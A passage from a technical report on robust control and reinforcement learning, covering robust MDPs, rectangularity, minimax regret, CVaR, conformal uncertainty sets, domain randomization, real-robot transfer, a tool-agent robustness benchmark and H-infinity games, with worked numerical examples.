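The faster controller has good classical margins. Its gain could more than double before the loop became unstable, and its phase margin is larger than the slower controller's. But if the vibration is at 12.5 radians per second instead of 13, and the damping is 3% lower than expected, the notch misses the vibration and the loop becomes unstable. Classical margins don't reveal this because they test a uniform change in gain or phase, which can't represent a shift in the vibration's frequency.

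A test based on an unstructured set would detect the problem, but it would also reject the slower controller. To cover the same 20% range with a norm-bounded set around the nominal model, the designer has to allow for a vibration at 10.4 radians per second. The true response there could be more than 22 times the nominal one, so the weight W must be about 22.5 at that frequency. With the slower controller, |T| is 0.052 there, so ‖WT‖∞ is at least 1.17 and the controller fails the small-gain test. The controller actually tolerates three times the stated parameter errors, so a designer who trusted this test would slow it further for no benefit.

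The same calculation can check performance as well as stability. Engineers add a fictitious error that connects the performance output back to the input, then test whether the enlarged loop is stable. In NASA's third example, the loop is stable for errors 2.2 times as large as the modelled ones. But even within the modelled range, the peak gain from the reference signal to the tracking error can rise from 1.13 to 2.16.

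### Robust Markov decision processes

Reinforcement learning has a counterpart to these methods, the robust Markov decision process. The agent knows only that the next-state probabilities lie in an uncertainty set, and it maximizes its worst-case return over that set. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Grand-Clément, 2026) traces the idea back to 1973. *Online Robust Reinforcement Learning Through Monte-Carlo Planning* (Dam, Panaganti and colleagues, 2025) credits the present framework to two 2005 papers, one by Garud Iyengar and the other by Arnab Nilim and Laurent El Ghaoui.

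Let v(s) be the highest return the agent can guarantee from state s. The robust Bellman equation is

v(s) = max over actions a of min over p in P(s, a) of Σ p(s′) [r(s, a, s′) + γ v(s′)]

Here P(s, a) contains the possible probability distributions over next states s′ after action a in state s. If it contains only one distribution, the minimum disappears and this is the ordinary Bellman equation of dynamic programming. To solve it, one can start with any guess for v and repeat three steps:

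1. For every state and action, find the distribution in P(s, a) that gives the lowest expected value under the current guess.
2. In every state, choose the action for which this lowest value is highest.
3. Use the result as the new guess for v(s).

Each round multiplies the largest error in v by at most γ, so with γ = 0.9 this error falls by at least 10% per round.

The equation uses a separate worst distribution for every state and action. The result is the true worst case only if all those distributions can occur together in one model. Rectangularity is the assumption that they can, meaning that the overall uncertainty set contains every combination of choices from the individual sets P(s, a). Iyengar (2002) proved in *Robust dynamic programming*, the technical report that preceded the 2005 paper, that the main results of ordinary dynamic programming carry over under this assumption.

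Rectangularity breaks one large problem into many small ones. With 100 states and 4 actions, a model has 40,000 transition probabilities. Under rectangularity, each round of dynamic programming requires solving 400 separate problems with 100 probabilities each, which is easy for common uncertainty sets. A weaker version requires independence only between states, so the distributions for different actions in the same state can be linked. It still permits dynamic programming if the set is convex, although the best policy may have to choose its actions at random.

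Without rectangularity, even finding the worst-case return of a given policy can be NP-hard. Grand-Clément adapts a proof that uses the problem of finding a tour that visits every point of a network once and returns to the start. Each point becomes a state, and the agent receives a reward of 1 only at the starting point. The uncertainty set contains the transition models that follow the network's links and send as much probability into each state as out of it, so the transition probabilities of different states depend on each other. The worst model keeps the agent away from the start for as long as possible. With n points, the worst-case return is exactly 1/(1 − γⁿ) if a complete tour exists and higher if it doesn't. An efficient method for computing the worst case would therefore also solve the tour problem. According to *Revisiting Subgradient Dominance in Robust MDPs* (2026), even approximating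 the worst case is NP-hard.

### Two rooms with the same floor

Rectangularity adds conservatism because real errors usually affect many states at once. The reactor has one value of *a* for all temperatures, and a robot that is heavier than modeled is heavier in every state. A small example, with numbers from one of Grand-Clément's proofs, shows how much conservatism comes from ignoring this.

A robot starts in one of two rooms with equal probability and makes a single decision. The rooms have the same floor, whose grip is an unknown number p between 0 and 1. In the first room, the robot's best action earns 1 − p. In the second room, it can wait and earn 0, or push a crate and earn 2p − 1.

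A rectangular set lets p differ between the rooms. The worst case is then p = 1 in the first room and p = 0 in the second, so the robot earns nothing in the first room and would lose 1 by pushing the crate in the second. The robust policy therefore waits in the second room, and its guaranteed return is 0.

With a single p for both rooms, the robot can do better by tossing a coin in the second room to decide whether to push. Its expected return is

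½(1 − p) + ½ · ½(2p − 1) = ¼

for every value of p. A floor that is bad for one room is good for the other, and the policy uses this to guarantee 1/4. The rectangular calculation misses this policy because its worst case combines two floors that can't exist together. If p is in fact 1, the policy that always waits earns nothing, while the best policy for that floor would earn 1/2.

Researchers have looked for sets that keep some of these links and still permit dynamic programming. In one proposal, a few shared factors generate the transition probabilities of all states. Dynamic programming then works if rewards don't depend on the next state, but Grand-Clément shows that under this condition every policy has the same worst-case return as in the rectangular version of the set. *Dynamic Programming-Compatible Uncertainty Sets in Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2024) similarly finds that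 existing non-rectangular models compatible with dynamic programming give essentially the same assessment of a policy as rectangular ones. Avoiding the pessimism of rectangular sets therefore seems to require giving up dynamic programming.

Another approach limits how often the transition probabilities can differ from the nominal model, for example to k times per run. The worst case then can't include a disaster at every step. However, this approach assumes that the agent knows how many deviations have occurred, and an agent that sees only the resulting states often can't tell.

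The size of a rectangular set also matters. Herremans, Anwar and Mercelis (2026), in *Post-Hoc Robustness for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, let a trained agent plan against worst-case changes in its predicted next state, up to a chosen radius. On a simulated one-legged robot with an altered body mass, increasing the radius improved robustness at first. Results were stable for radii between 0.045 and 0.075, but performance had declined by 0.12. This agrees with the reactor calculation, although the method only approximates the worst case.

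### What no controller can avoid

Some poor performance remains however well the designer chooses the set. Let L(jω) be the response of the whole loop at frequency ω, and let S = 1/(1 + L) be the sensitivity. Feedback multiplies a disturbance of frequency ω by |S(jω)|, so it suppresses the disturbance where this is below 1 and amplifies it where it is above 1. Bode's sensitivity integral, named after the engineer Hendrik Bode, holds for every stable linear feedback loop in continuous time whose response L falls off at least as fast as 1/ω² at high frequencies:

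∫ ln |S(jω)| dω = π × (sum of the real parts of the unstable poles of L)

The integral runs from zero to infinity. An unstable pole corresponds to a motion that grows by itself, and the pole's real part is the growth rate. If the plant has no unstable poles, the right side is zero, and all suppression requires equal amplification at other frequencies, measured on a logarithmic scale. Engineers call this the waterbed effect. An unstable plant is worse because the amplification must exceed the suppression.

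Suppose a designer wants to reduce all disturbances below 1 radian per second by a factor of ten. This contributes −2.3 to the integral. With an unlimited range of frequencies, the controller could spread the compensating amplification so widely that it would be negligible at every frequency. But the model becomes unreliable above some frequency, and the loop response has to be small there, which keeps |S| close to 1. If that frequency is 10 radians per second, disturbances at some frequency between 1 and 10 radians per second must grow by a factor of at least 1.3. If it is 3 radians per second, the factor is at least 3.2. For a plant with one motion that grows at a rate of 1 per second, the two minimum factors are 1.8 and 15.

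The amplification also makes the loop fragile, since the shortest distance from L to the critical point, where the loop becomes unstable, is 1 divided by the largest value of |S|. All of this applies to a learned linear policy too, because the integral doesn't depend on how the controller was chosen.

Model uncertainty limits the range of frequencies a controller can use, and this range affects how much amplification Bode's integral requires. If the errors that limit the range are real, that amplification is unavoidable. But if the designer included them without good reason, a better model would allow a wider range, so part of the performance loss is due to conservatism.

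### Minimizing regret instead of cost

When the set is as good as the designer can make it, the remaining choice is the objective. Minimax regret is the usual name for the variant that Fujinami and colleagues use, which minimizes the largest loss instead of the largest cost. For the reactor, the losses relative to the best policy for each value of a are:

| Rule | Loss if a = 0.5 | Loss if a = 1.0 | Loss if a = 1.5 |
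|---|---|---|---|
| Certainty equivalence | 0.27 | 0.00 | 3.59 |
| Worst-case cost | 1.53 | 0.38 | 0.04 |
| Minimax regret | 0.64 | 0.08 | 0.64 |

The worst-case rule has large losses in the two easier cases, in exchange for a cost of 2.67 instead of 3.27 in the hardest one (a = 1.5). Minimax regret has the higher cost there but spreads the loss more evenly. *Minimax decision rules for planning under uncertainty* (2022) compares the two rules on random two-scenario problems, and minimax regret has the lower average cost in simulation.

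Rectangularity remains a problem under minimax regret. In *Minimax Regret Optimisation for Robust Planning in Uncertain Markov Decision Processes*, Rigter, Lacerda and Hawes (2020) derive a Bellman equation for regret and use it to find the exact optimum when errors in different states are independent. When errors are linked, they let the worst-case model change only every n steps. With n = 1 this is the rectangular problem, and as n grows it approaches the original one, but the computation can grow exponentially with n.

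They tested the method on medical treatment, disaster rescue and the navigation of an underwater glider, where the same forecast of ocean currents has to apply to the whole route. It generally had a lower maximum regret than standard robust dynamic programming, and increasing n helped substantially. The comparison somewhat favours the method, which is designed to minimize maximum regret. The improvement with n is more informative because it shows how much the independence assumption had hurt performance.

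Regret is the wrong measure when a limit is absolute. If a reactor vessel bursts at a certain temperature, it doesn't help that the policy performed almost as well as the best one for that reactor model. A minimax-regret policy can have a higher worst-case cost in order to avoid larger regret under another model, so the designer has to impose absolute limits separately.

### Averaging over the worst few per cent

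Conditional value at risk (CVaR) is the average cost in the worst few per cent of cases. With a level of 95% and 10,000 sampled models, it is the mean of the 500 highest costs. At 0% it is the ordinary mean, as in domain randomization, and as the level approaches 100% it approaches the worst case. The designer can therefore choose how much weight to give rare failures, but needs a probability distribution over models to do so.

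Kassarian and colleagues applied CVaR to the attitude control of a flexible spacecraft with 43 uncertain mechanical parameters. Most of these followed a bell curve cut off at three standard deviations, so a case in which many of them are extreme at once is very unlikely. The aim was to reduce the variance of the actuator command caused by sensor noise. Two further requirements concerned the distance from instability and the accuracy of tracking, with measures scaled so that values up to 1 are acceptable. The two designs compare as follows:

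| | Worst-case design | CVaR design (95%) |
|---|---|---|
| Actuator measure, mean | 1.03 | 0.70 |
| Actuator measure, worst case | 1.17 | 0.79 |
| Stability requirement, CVaR | 0.92 | 0.98 |
| Stability requirement, worst case | 0.93 | 2.05 |
| Tracking requirement, worst case | 1.00 | 1.05 |

The actuator measure fell by about 30%, even in the worst case. In return, the worst value of the stability requirement rose from 0.93 to 2.05. The limit of 1 corresponds to a distance of 0.5 from the critical point, so the worst-case distance is only about 0.24. Such cases are very rare. The highest value in 10,000 samples was 1.58, which implies with 99.99% confidence that at least 99.9% of cases are below 1.58. Kassarian and colleagues still required stability in every case and checked it with a worst-case search, so only the requirements on performance and the size of the margin were probabilistic.

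Kassarian and colleagues attribute the 30% gain to relaxing the stability requirement, but some of it may come from searching further. The worst-case design had a value of 0.93 for that requirement, so it wasn't at the limit. Both searches can stop at a controller that is only locally optimal, and the CVaR search started from the finished worst-case design.

The result also depends on the distribution, which Kassarian and colleagues assume is known exactly. If large deviations are more common than the bell curves imply, so are the cases with reduced margins. A worst-case design over the same range wouldn't be affected, because it doesn't use the probabilities.

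### Sizing the set from data

Conformal prediction is a statistical method for turning the past errors of a predictor into a set that contains the truth with a chosen probability. Patel and colleagues use it for families of machines whose dynamics depend on their design, such as aircraft wings of different shapes. The procedure has four steps:

1. Estimate A and B for a number of existing machines from recorded runs.
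2. Train a predictor of A and B on some of the machines.
3. On the remaining machines, measure the distance between the predicted and the estimated matrices.
4. For a new machine, form the set of all matrices within a radius q of the prediction, where q is slightly above the desired percentile of the measured distances.

With 200 machines in step 3 and a desired coverage of 95%, q is the 191st smallest distance. The set then has at least 95% coverage on average over new machines from the same population, whatever the distribution of the errors. The matrices from step 1 are estimates, so extending the guarantee to the true dynamics requires an additional assumption about how those dynamics vary around the prediction. The robust policy minimizes the worst-case cost over the set, and the upper bound on its regret increases with the size of the set.

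In the 2024 version of the paper, Patel and colleagues tested this on five simulated systems, with 1,000 new designs for each. The table shows the median regret as a percentage of the lowest possible cost and, in brackets, how often the controller was unstable on the true system. The comparison is with whichever other method had the lowest median regret.

| System | Conformal set | Best other method |
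|---|---|---|
| Airfoil | 0.1% (27%) | 0.9% (29%) |
| Load positioning | 0.1% (7%) | 0.6% (8%) |
| Rotating pendulum | 14.6% (67%) | 10.6% (67%) |
| DC microgrid | 0.0% (41%) | 0.1% (7%) |
| Nuclear plant | 24.1% (56%) | 50.6% (50%) |

The conformal method has the lowest median regret on four of the five systems, but the medians leave out unstable cases, whose cost is infinite. On the microgrid, it is nearly perfect when it works but fails in 41% of cases. An H-infinity controller fails in 7% and loses almost no performance, so most engineers would prefer it there. The conformal method's clearest successes are the airfoil and the load positioning system, where it is better on both measures.

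The high failure rates are surprising for a method with a coverage guarantee. Patel and colleagues report that the sets had the intended coverage, so most of the failures probably didn't happen because the true system was outside the set. The bound on regret also requires a controller that stabilizes every system in the set. If the set is large, such a controller may not exist, or the search may not find it. Patel and colleagues acknowledge that their algorithm can leave the region of stabilizing controllers and that no efficient correction is known. They consider this irrelevant for practical systems, but the results in the table make that hard to accept.

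Conformal prediction also determines only the size of the set. The set's shape comes from the distance measure, which here treats all errors in A and B alike, as the unstructured set did in the crossfeed example. A distance measure that reflected how the machines differ could give a smaller set with the same coverage.

CVaR needs a distribution over models, and conformal prediction needs a sample of comparable systems. A manufacturer of wings or satellites may have both, but the designer of the first system of its kind may have neither. The remaining options are to use physical knowledge about which errors can occur together and to choose between minimizing cost and minimizing regret.

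## Domain randomization and average performance across models

A designer who can assign probabilities to the possible models can average over them instead of planning for the worst one. In practice, domain randomization has five steps:

1. Choose which simulator parameters to vary. *Robot Learning From Randomized Simulations* lists the inertia and geometry of bodies and the parameters of friction and contact models as typical choices.
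2. Choose a range and a distribution for each parameter, for example a mass anywhere between 0.8 and 1.2 kg with equal probability.
3. At the start of each training episode, draw one value for every parameter and build the simulator from those values.
4. Run the current policy in that simulator and record the rewards.
5. Adjust the policy to increase the average return over many such episodes, then go back to step 3.

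The policy usually doesn't receive the sampled values, so the same policy has to work for a light arm and a heavy one. Training requires no equations of motion and no search for the worst model, and a designer can run thousands of simulators in parallel. This convenience explains much of the method's popularity, but it doesn't show whether its policies are better than robust ones.

### Three methods on the same data

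Fujinami and colleagues compared domain randomization with certainty equivalence and robust control on LQR problems in which every entry of A and B is unknown. The designer runs N experiments with random inputs, fits A and B by least squares, and computes an ellipsoid around the estimate that contains the true values with a chosen probability. Certainty equivalence uses only the centre of the ellipsoid. Robust control minimizes the largest regret over the whole ellipsoid. Domain randomization minimizes the average cost over the ellipsoid, weighting every point equally.

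The comparison uses upper bounds on each policy's excess cost. Fujinami and colleagues derive the bounds for domain randomization and robust control, and take the one for certainty equivalence from earlier work. Each bound has a leading term, which dominates when there is plenty of data, and a burn-in time, the number of experiments needed for the bound to hold. The table leaves out constants and the factors that all three burn-in times share.

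| Method | Leading term | Burn-in time grows with |
|---|---|---|
| Certainty equivalence | tr(HF⁻¹)/N | ‖P‖¹⁰ |
| Robust control | d‖HF⁻¹‖/N | the larger of ‖P‖⁴ and 1/r² |
| Domain randomization | tr(HF⁻¹)/N | ‖P‖¹¹β¹⁶ |

The matrix F is the Fisher information, which measures how much information an experiment gives about each parameter. H measures how steeply the cost rises when the designer computes the controller from a wrong estimate. The trace, tr, adds up the harm from errors in all directions, while d‖HF⁻¹‖ counts the harm from the worst direction d times, once for each unknown parameter. A system with three states and three inputs has 18 unknown parameters. If errors in only one direction mattered, the leading term for robust control would be at least 18 times as large as the other two.

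P is the solution of the Riccati equation, and its norm is large when the system is hard to control even with a perfect model. β is the larger of 1 and the norm of B. The radius r describes how coarse an estimate can be before robust control fails. Every set of models within distance r of the true system must contain one whose optimal controller stabilizes the whole set.

### Why the amount of data matters

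Fujinami and colleagues illustrate the problem of scarce data with a one-state system. The true a is 1.05, b is 1, and the cost weights are q = 1 and r = 1,000, where the large r heavily penalizes control effort. Suppose the estimate of a is 1.01. Certainty equivalence then gives the gain K = −0.0424, which would shrink deviations by about 3% per step if the estimate were right. On the true system, each step multiplies deviations by 1.05 − 0.0424 = 1.0076, so they double about every 92 steps and the cost is infinite.

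Now suppose the designer also knows that the estimate could be off by up to 0.05 in either direction. Minimizing the average cost over that interval, or the largest regret, gives a stronger gain:

| Rule | K | Cost if a = 1.01 | Cost if a = 1.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certainty equivalence | −0.042 | 43.9 | infinite |
| Domain randomization | −0.082 | 55.5 | 123 |
| Robust control | −0.088 | 58.5 | 117 |
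| Lowest possible cost | | 43.9 | 112 |

Averaging and robust control, which both account for the uncertainty, stabilize the true system. Averaging performs better if the estimate is correct, while robust control performs better if the true value is near the edge of the interval.

With plentiful data, the set is so small that all three controllers are stable, and the remaining loss in performance comes from small errors in the gain. Robust control still shifts its controller to protect against the most harmful error in the set. Domain randomization weights errors in all directions by how common they are, and the errors largely cancel because the distribution is symmetric around the estimate. Its controller therefore approaches the certainty-equivalent one.

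The burn-in times are far too loose to estimate how much data a designer needs. They are sufficient conditions, so a method may work with far less data. In the one-state example ‖P‖ is about 112, so the factors in the table are roughly 10²⁰ for certainty equivalence, 10⁸ for robust control and 10²² for domain randomization. Read as estimates, they would also imply that domain randomization needs the most data, which the experiments contradict.

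The first experiment used a system with three weakly coupled states, each of which grows by about 1% per step without control. Over 500 random seeds, domain randomization and robust control both stabilized it with fewer experiments than certainty equivalence. As data accumulated, the median excess cost of domain randomization fell faster than that of robust control and eventually matched that of certainty equivalence. The robust controller was approximate because it guarded against 30 models sampled from an 18-dimensional ellipsoid.

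In the second experiment, run with 100 seeds, the controller had to balance a pendulum of unknown mass, length and gravity. Domain randomization planned each action by averaging over 15 sampled pendulums and did better than certainty equivalence when data were scarce. Fujinami and colleagues did not test robust control on this nonlinear problem.

The support for the main claims is uneven:

| Claim | Status |
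|---|---|
| With enough data, averaging reaches the best possible rate, up to a constant | Proved |
| The excess cost of robust control falls as 1/N (earlier proofs gave 1/√N) | Proved |
| Robust control has a smaller sufficient burn-in time on many systems | Proved as a bound, and observed on the three-state system |
| Robust control remains less efficient when data are plentiful | Conjectured, and observed on the three-state system |
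| Averaging needs less data than certainty equivalence | Conjectured, and observed in both experiments |

All the proofs assume realizability, so they cover errors from limited data but not errors from a simulator of the wrong form. Fujinami and colleagues consider robustness to the second kind of error a key reason for the method's success in robotics, but they leave its analysis to future work.

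The last claim in the table could not be proved because a policy with a low average cost might still have a very high cost near the true system. How high depends on the cost function.

### When averaging enforces stability

An unstable system has infinite LQR cost, so minimizing the average cost also forces the controller to stabilize every sampled model, as a worst-case method would. The averaging in the theoretical comparison above therefore already includes a strict safety requirement.

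Domain randomization only works if at least one controller in the chosen class stabilizes every model in the set, an assumption called simultaneous stabilizability. For a system with one state and b = 1, a fixed gain K has to keep a + K between −1 and 1 for every possible a, so the values of a must span less than 2. *Policy Gradient over History-Dependent Policy Classes for LQR with Domain Randomization* gives the example of a = 1.1 and a = −1.1, which are 2.2 apart. Every fixed gain then has an infinite average cost, so the objective can't be used to choose between them.

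A policy with one step of memory solves this example by using u(t) = −0.21 x(t−1). Over two steps, both systems multiply a deviation by 1.1² = 1.21 regardless of the sign of a, so the same correction works for both. Memory also helped with simulated pendulums whose mass and length ranged from 0.5 to 5. The search found a controller that stabilized all ten sampled pendulums once controllers could use the latest five states.

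A linear controller with memory isn't always enough. If a is 1 and b is either 1.1 or −1.1, an action that corrects the deviation in one system increases it in the other, and no linear controller stabilizes both. A nonlinear policy could make a small test movement, observe the direction of the response, and use it to choose the sign of later actions. Blondel and Gevers proved in 1993 that, for three or more linear systems, no finite procedure of arithmetic and comparisons can always decide whether one linear controller stabilizes them all.

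Recent algorithms for the averaged LQR problem make the requirement explicit. *Policy Iteration for Domain Randomized Linear Quadratic Systems*, from September 2026, assumes simultaneous stabilizability and starts from a controller that stabilizes all sampled models. Each round has three steps:

1. Compute the future cost and the typical size of deviations for each model under the current gain.
2. Hold those quantities fixed and solve for the gain at which the gradient of the average cost is zero.
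3. Move only part of the way to that gain, so that every sampled model stays stable.

The paper proves that a suitable step always exists. If the average cost is also smooth, it falls in every round and its gradient approaches zero. The gradient can also approach zero at a gain that isn't the best, so the paper guarantees the best gain only under an added condition called gradient dominance, which means that a small gradient implies a nearly optimal cost. In a test with 50 pendulums whose mass and length varied by up to 25%, the algorithm reached the optimum from two different starting gains.

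Other proofs derive gradient dominance instead of assuming it, but only for models that are very similar. *Policy Gradient for LQR with Domain Randomization* does this for a fixed sample of models. It also shows how to find a starting controller by training with a low discount factor, which keeps the cost finite despite instability, and then raising the factor to 1. *On Globally Optimal Stochastic Policy Gradient Methods for Domain Randomized LQR Synthesis* (Nguyen-Le and Matni, 2026) proves convergence for the more common practice of drawing new models at every update, if the first controller stabilizes all possible models. For the reactor with a, b, q and r all equal to 1, the proof requires the possible values of a to differ by less than a millionth. Practical ranges are far wider, so these proofs do not account for successful training on them.

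An implementation can also fail to enforce stability across the sampled models. The algorithm in Fujinami and colleagues' experiments starts from the certainty-equivalent controller and skips any sampled model that the current policy doesn't stabilize, because its gradient isn't finite. A model that the initial controller doesn't stabilize therefore contributes nothing to the first update, even though it makes the objective infinite.

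### Bounded rewards permit rare failures

Most reinforcement learning tasks have bounded returns, so averaging doesn't enforce success on every model. Suppose returns lie between 0 and 1. One policy scores 1.00 on 99% of the models and 0 on the rest, while another scores 0.90 on every model. Their averages are 0.99 and 0.90, so domain randomization selects the first policy. It would still select the first policy if that policy failed on 9% of the models. More training doesn't help, because the objective is average return and the first policy's is higher.

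The steadier policy would have the higher average only if the designer scored failure below −9. It also wins, by 0.90 to 0.80, under conditional value at risk over the worst 5% of models. With either method, the designer has to decide how bad a failure is compared with a small loss of performance everywhere else. The LQR cost removes that choice because it is infinite for any model the controller fails to stabilize.

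The cost in Fujinami and colleagues' pendulum experiment is bounded. A pendulum within 45 degrees of upright incurs a small cost for its angle, speed and motor effort, while one outside that range incurs a flat cost of 50 per step. Within the range, the angle cost never exceeds 0.62, so letting the pendulum fall to save effort rarely lowers the total cost. The robustness in this experiment therefore depends partly on a penalty the designers set by hand.

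A separate limit on harm has the same problem if the designer averages the harm across simulators. Suppose a robot's expected collision cost must stay below 1, and a policy has a cost of 0.5 on nine simulators and 5 on the tenth. The average is 0.95, which satisfies the limit, but a real robot that resembles the tenth simulator would have a cost five times the limit. *SPiDR* (As, Qu et al., 2025) adds a penalty wherever randomized simulators disagree about the next state. It proves that the policy respects the limit on the real system if the penalty is large enough to cover the gap between simulation and reality. Its policies also satisfied the constraints on two real robots without any training on the hardware.

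The size of that gap is unknown before deployment, so the disagreement between simulators has to serve as a proxy for it. This works best when the real system is close to the simulated ones. If all the simulators leave out the same effect, their predictions can agree and still be wrong.

### What the distribution means

The example with 99% of models assumes a meaningful probability distribution over models. Recht (2026), in *Reticulating Splines*, asks what it means to sample a surface's coefficient of friction, and what the right distribution would be. The coefficient of a particular dry floor isn't randomly resampled each day.

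The distribution could describe at least two things. If it describes the floors that a fleet of robots will encounter, a 1% failure rate means that about one robot in a hundred fails, which an operator could measure and might accept. If it describes the designer's uncertainty about a single floor, the robot will either work every time or fail every time on that floor, and the 1% is only as reliable as the designer's judgment. The training procedure is identical in both cases, so the designer can't tell from the average return which kind of risk they have accepted.

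Recht notes that control theorists have minimized expected cost over uncertain parameters since the 1960s, an approach called dual control, and that this also required a good prior model of the parameters. Recht warns too that errors in different parts of a system can depend on each other. In the earlier crossfeed example, randomizing each actuator's gain separately would never produce a failure, however wide the ranges, because the dangerous error is a leak between the actuators.

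One response is to learn the distribution from data. *Statistical Guarantees for Offline Domain Randomization* (Fickinger, Bendahi and Russell, 2025) analyses a method that fits a bell-shaped distribution over the simulator's parameters by maximizing the probability of transitions recorded from the real system, then trains a policy on simulators drawn from that distribution. The paper proves that the fitted distribution shrinks to a single point at the true parameters as the number of recorded transitions grows. The proof assumes that the simulator can reproduce the real system, varies smoothly with its parameters, and gives every recorded transition a probability bounded away from zero. It also assumes that the data are informative enough to rule out every other distribution.

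That last condition can fail in ordinary operation. If the reactor always ran with the gain K = −1 during recording, the data determine only the factor a + bK. A reactor with a = 1.5 and b = 1 and one with a = 1 and b = 0.5 both have a factor of 0.5, so their recordings look the same. If the new policy uses K = −0.4, the factor is 1.1 in the first reactor and 0.8 in the second, so only the first is unstable. Recht points out that robots have this problem because their low-level controllers stay on for safety.

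Fickinger and colleagues show that when the data can't separate such cases, the fit converges to the set of distributions that explain the recordings equally well. The method may then pick any of them, including one that puts all its weight on the safe reactor. If no parameter values reproduce the real system, the fit converges to the distribution that best predicts the recorded transitions, which may predict poorly in states that the new policy visits. Even when all the assumptions hold, the method approaches certainty equivalence as data accumulate, because the fitted distribution shrinks toward a single point and the randomization disappears.

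### Evidence from robots

Domain randomization has nevertheless worked on many real robots. In Tobin and colleagues' original experiment, a detector trained only on synthetic images with random textures, lighting and camera positions located real objects to within about 1.5 cm. Later researchers randomized mass, friction, damping and delays in simulation, and a robot arm trained this way could push real objects without further training. OpenAI widened the randomization ranges automatically as its policy improved, and the resulting robot hand manipulated a physical Rubik's Cube. *What Transfers in Robot Learning?* (He and Xu, 2026) reviews 232 works on reusing robot experience, up to November 2026.

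In 2018, Jie Tan and colleagues found that randomizing the dynamics was not enough to transfer a four-legged robot's gait from simulation to hardware. They first had to improve the model of the actuators, the motors that move the legs, and then randomized only the remaining uncertainty. This is plausibly because no choice of mass or friction will correct a simulated motor that responds wrongly to commands. Jemin Hwangbo and colleagues dealt with a similar structural error in 2019 by replacing the actuator equations with a neural network trained on data. Policies trained in that simulator worked on the real robot immediately and could get it back up after a fall.

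Some successful policies also adapt while they run. He and Xu describe walking robots that infer properties of the ground and of their own bodies from recent movements, in one case within a fraction of a second. These policies train on randomized simulators but don't have to respond the same way in all of them. Memory helped in a similar way when a could be 1.1 or −1.1.

These results show that the method can work, but they are weak evidence about how often it does. He and Xu graded one claim from each of 185 papers on all kinds of robot transfer. In 145 of the papers, the experiment isolated the effect of whatever the robot reused, such as a simulator or a trained policy. Only 15 of these also reported how much the results varied, and He and Xu found no independent replication. They chose the papers for relevance, so the proportions may not hold for the whole field. They also note that researchers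 still set randomization ranges largely by trial and error.

### Language-model agents that use tools

Language models that call software tools face a similar gap between training and deployment. Zhou, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *AgentRobustBench*, built a benchmark of 199 tasks and 22 kinds of disturbance, which they based on documented failures. They divide these into four groups:

- Observation: typing errors in the request, or reworded requests and tool descriptions.
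- Action: extra tools that duplicate or resemble the correct one.
- Reward: misleading names, costs or response times in the tool descriptions.
- Transition: a timeout, a refused login or another error after the first call.

In the reward group, the definition of a correct answer stays the same, and only the information the agent uses to choose a tool becomes misleading. The group therefore doesn't involve a wrong reward function in this report's sense.

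Zhou and colleagues trained a model with 3 billion parameters by reinforcement learning on about 4,000 examples with disturbances from the first three groups. They compared it with a public model of the same size that had the same training on clean examples. The table shows how far accuracy falls below its level on undisturbed tasks, in percentage points:

| Disturbance | Clean training | Randomized training |
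|---|---|---|
| Observation | 2.0 | 0.9 |
| Action | 14.3 | 14.7 |
| Reward | 45.0 | 33.1 |
| Transition | 31.5 | 23.1 |

Accuracy on undisturbed tasks was about 64% for both models. The reward and transition gaps each shrank by roughly a quarter, and both changes were statistically significant. The observation gap was already small, and the action gap did not shrink even though the training included action disturbances. Zhou and colleagues suspect that telling apart tools with the same name depends more on the model's capacity than on its training data.

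The improvement on transition errors is surprising because training included no such errors. Zhou and colleagues attribute it to persistence. After an error, the model trained on clean data gave up without making another call in 380 cases, while the randomized model did so in about 240. The randomized model made slightly more wrong calls, about 462 versus 428, but had fewer total failures, 702 versus 808. So randomization can teach a habit that helps outside the training distribution, though most of the transition gap remained.

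Zhou and colleagues also tested how much it matters to include the right disturbances in training. Training only on observation and action disturbances raised accuracy on reward disturbances from 18.8% to 23.0%. A training set of the same size that included reward disturbances raised it to 30.3%, so training without them achieved about a third of the improvement.

The benchmark covers only single requests, and its error estimates reflect the choice of test tasks, not differences between training runs. Larger models were not reliably more robust. Among the 21 models tested, one with 32 billion parameters lost 50.9 points on reward disturbances, while an 8-billion-parameter model from the same family lost 42.9.

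## Adversarial training and worst-case games

Domain randomization trains on a dangerous model only when it happens to draw one. Adversarial training instead sets the policy against an adversary that searches for conditions in which the policy does badly. The adversary is usually a second policy that gains reward when the first loses reward. The idea comes from control theory, where the game between a controller and its worst disturbance can be solved exactly for linear systems.

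### A disturbance that pays for its energy

H-infinity control looks for the controller that minimizes the H-infinity norm from the disturbance to the performance output. *Interplay Between Game Theory and Control Theory* (2020) sets this up as a game. Take the reactor with a and b both equal to 1, so that x(t+1) = x(t) + u(t) + w(t), but let an opponent choose w(t) instead of drawing it at random. Each step adds

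x² + u² − γ²w²

to a running total. The controller chooses u to keep the total low, and the opponent chooses w to make it high. The energy of a signal is the sum of its squares, so the opponent pays a price of γ² for each unit of energy. The game is zero-sum because whatever one player gains, the other loses.

Suppose the reactor starts on target. The opponent can always get a total of zero by doing nothing. If the controller can keep the total from ever rising above zero, the combined energy of x and u is at most γ² times the energy of w, so the H-infinity norm is at most γ. *On the Regret of H∞ Control* (2022) explains that the lowest γ at which the game has a solution gives the H-infinity controller.

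To solve the game, suppose the total still to come from a deviation x is px² for some number p. Then

px² = min over u of max over w of [x² + u² − γ²w² + p(x + u + w)²]

The terms in w² add up to (p − γ²)w². If p is larger than γ², a harder push always adds more to the total than it costs, so the opponent's gain has no limit. If p is smaller than γ², both players have a best choice:

u = −(p − 1)x and w = (p − 1)x/γ², where p = ½[1 + √(1 + 4γ²/(γ² − 1))]

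This is the one-state case of the Riccati equations in *An Online Learning Analysis of Minimax Adaptive Control* (2023), which impose the same condition on p in matrix form. The results for three prices are:

| γ² | K | Tolerated increase in a | Cost under unit noise | Largest energy ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Infinite | −0.618 | 0.618 | 1.618 | 3.62 |
| 4 | −0.758 | 0.758 | 1.67 | 2.74 |
| 2 | −1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |

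With an infinite penalty on its disturbances, the opponent does nothing, and the solution is LQR. As the penalty falls, the controller corrects deviations more strongly. This keeps the factor a + K below 1 for larger values of a, and the tolerated increase in a equals the size of K. The tolerated decrease shrinks from 1.38 to 1, so the controller with K = −1 tolerates equal errors in both directions. Under ordinary random noise, its loss is 24% higher than LQR's.

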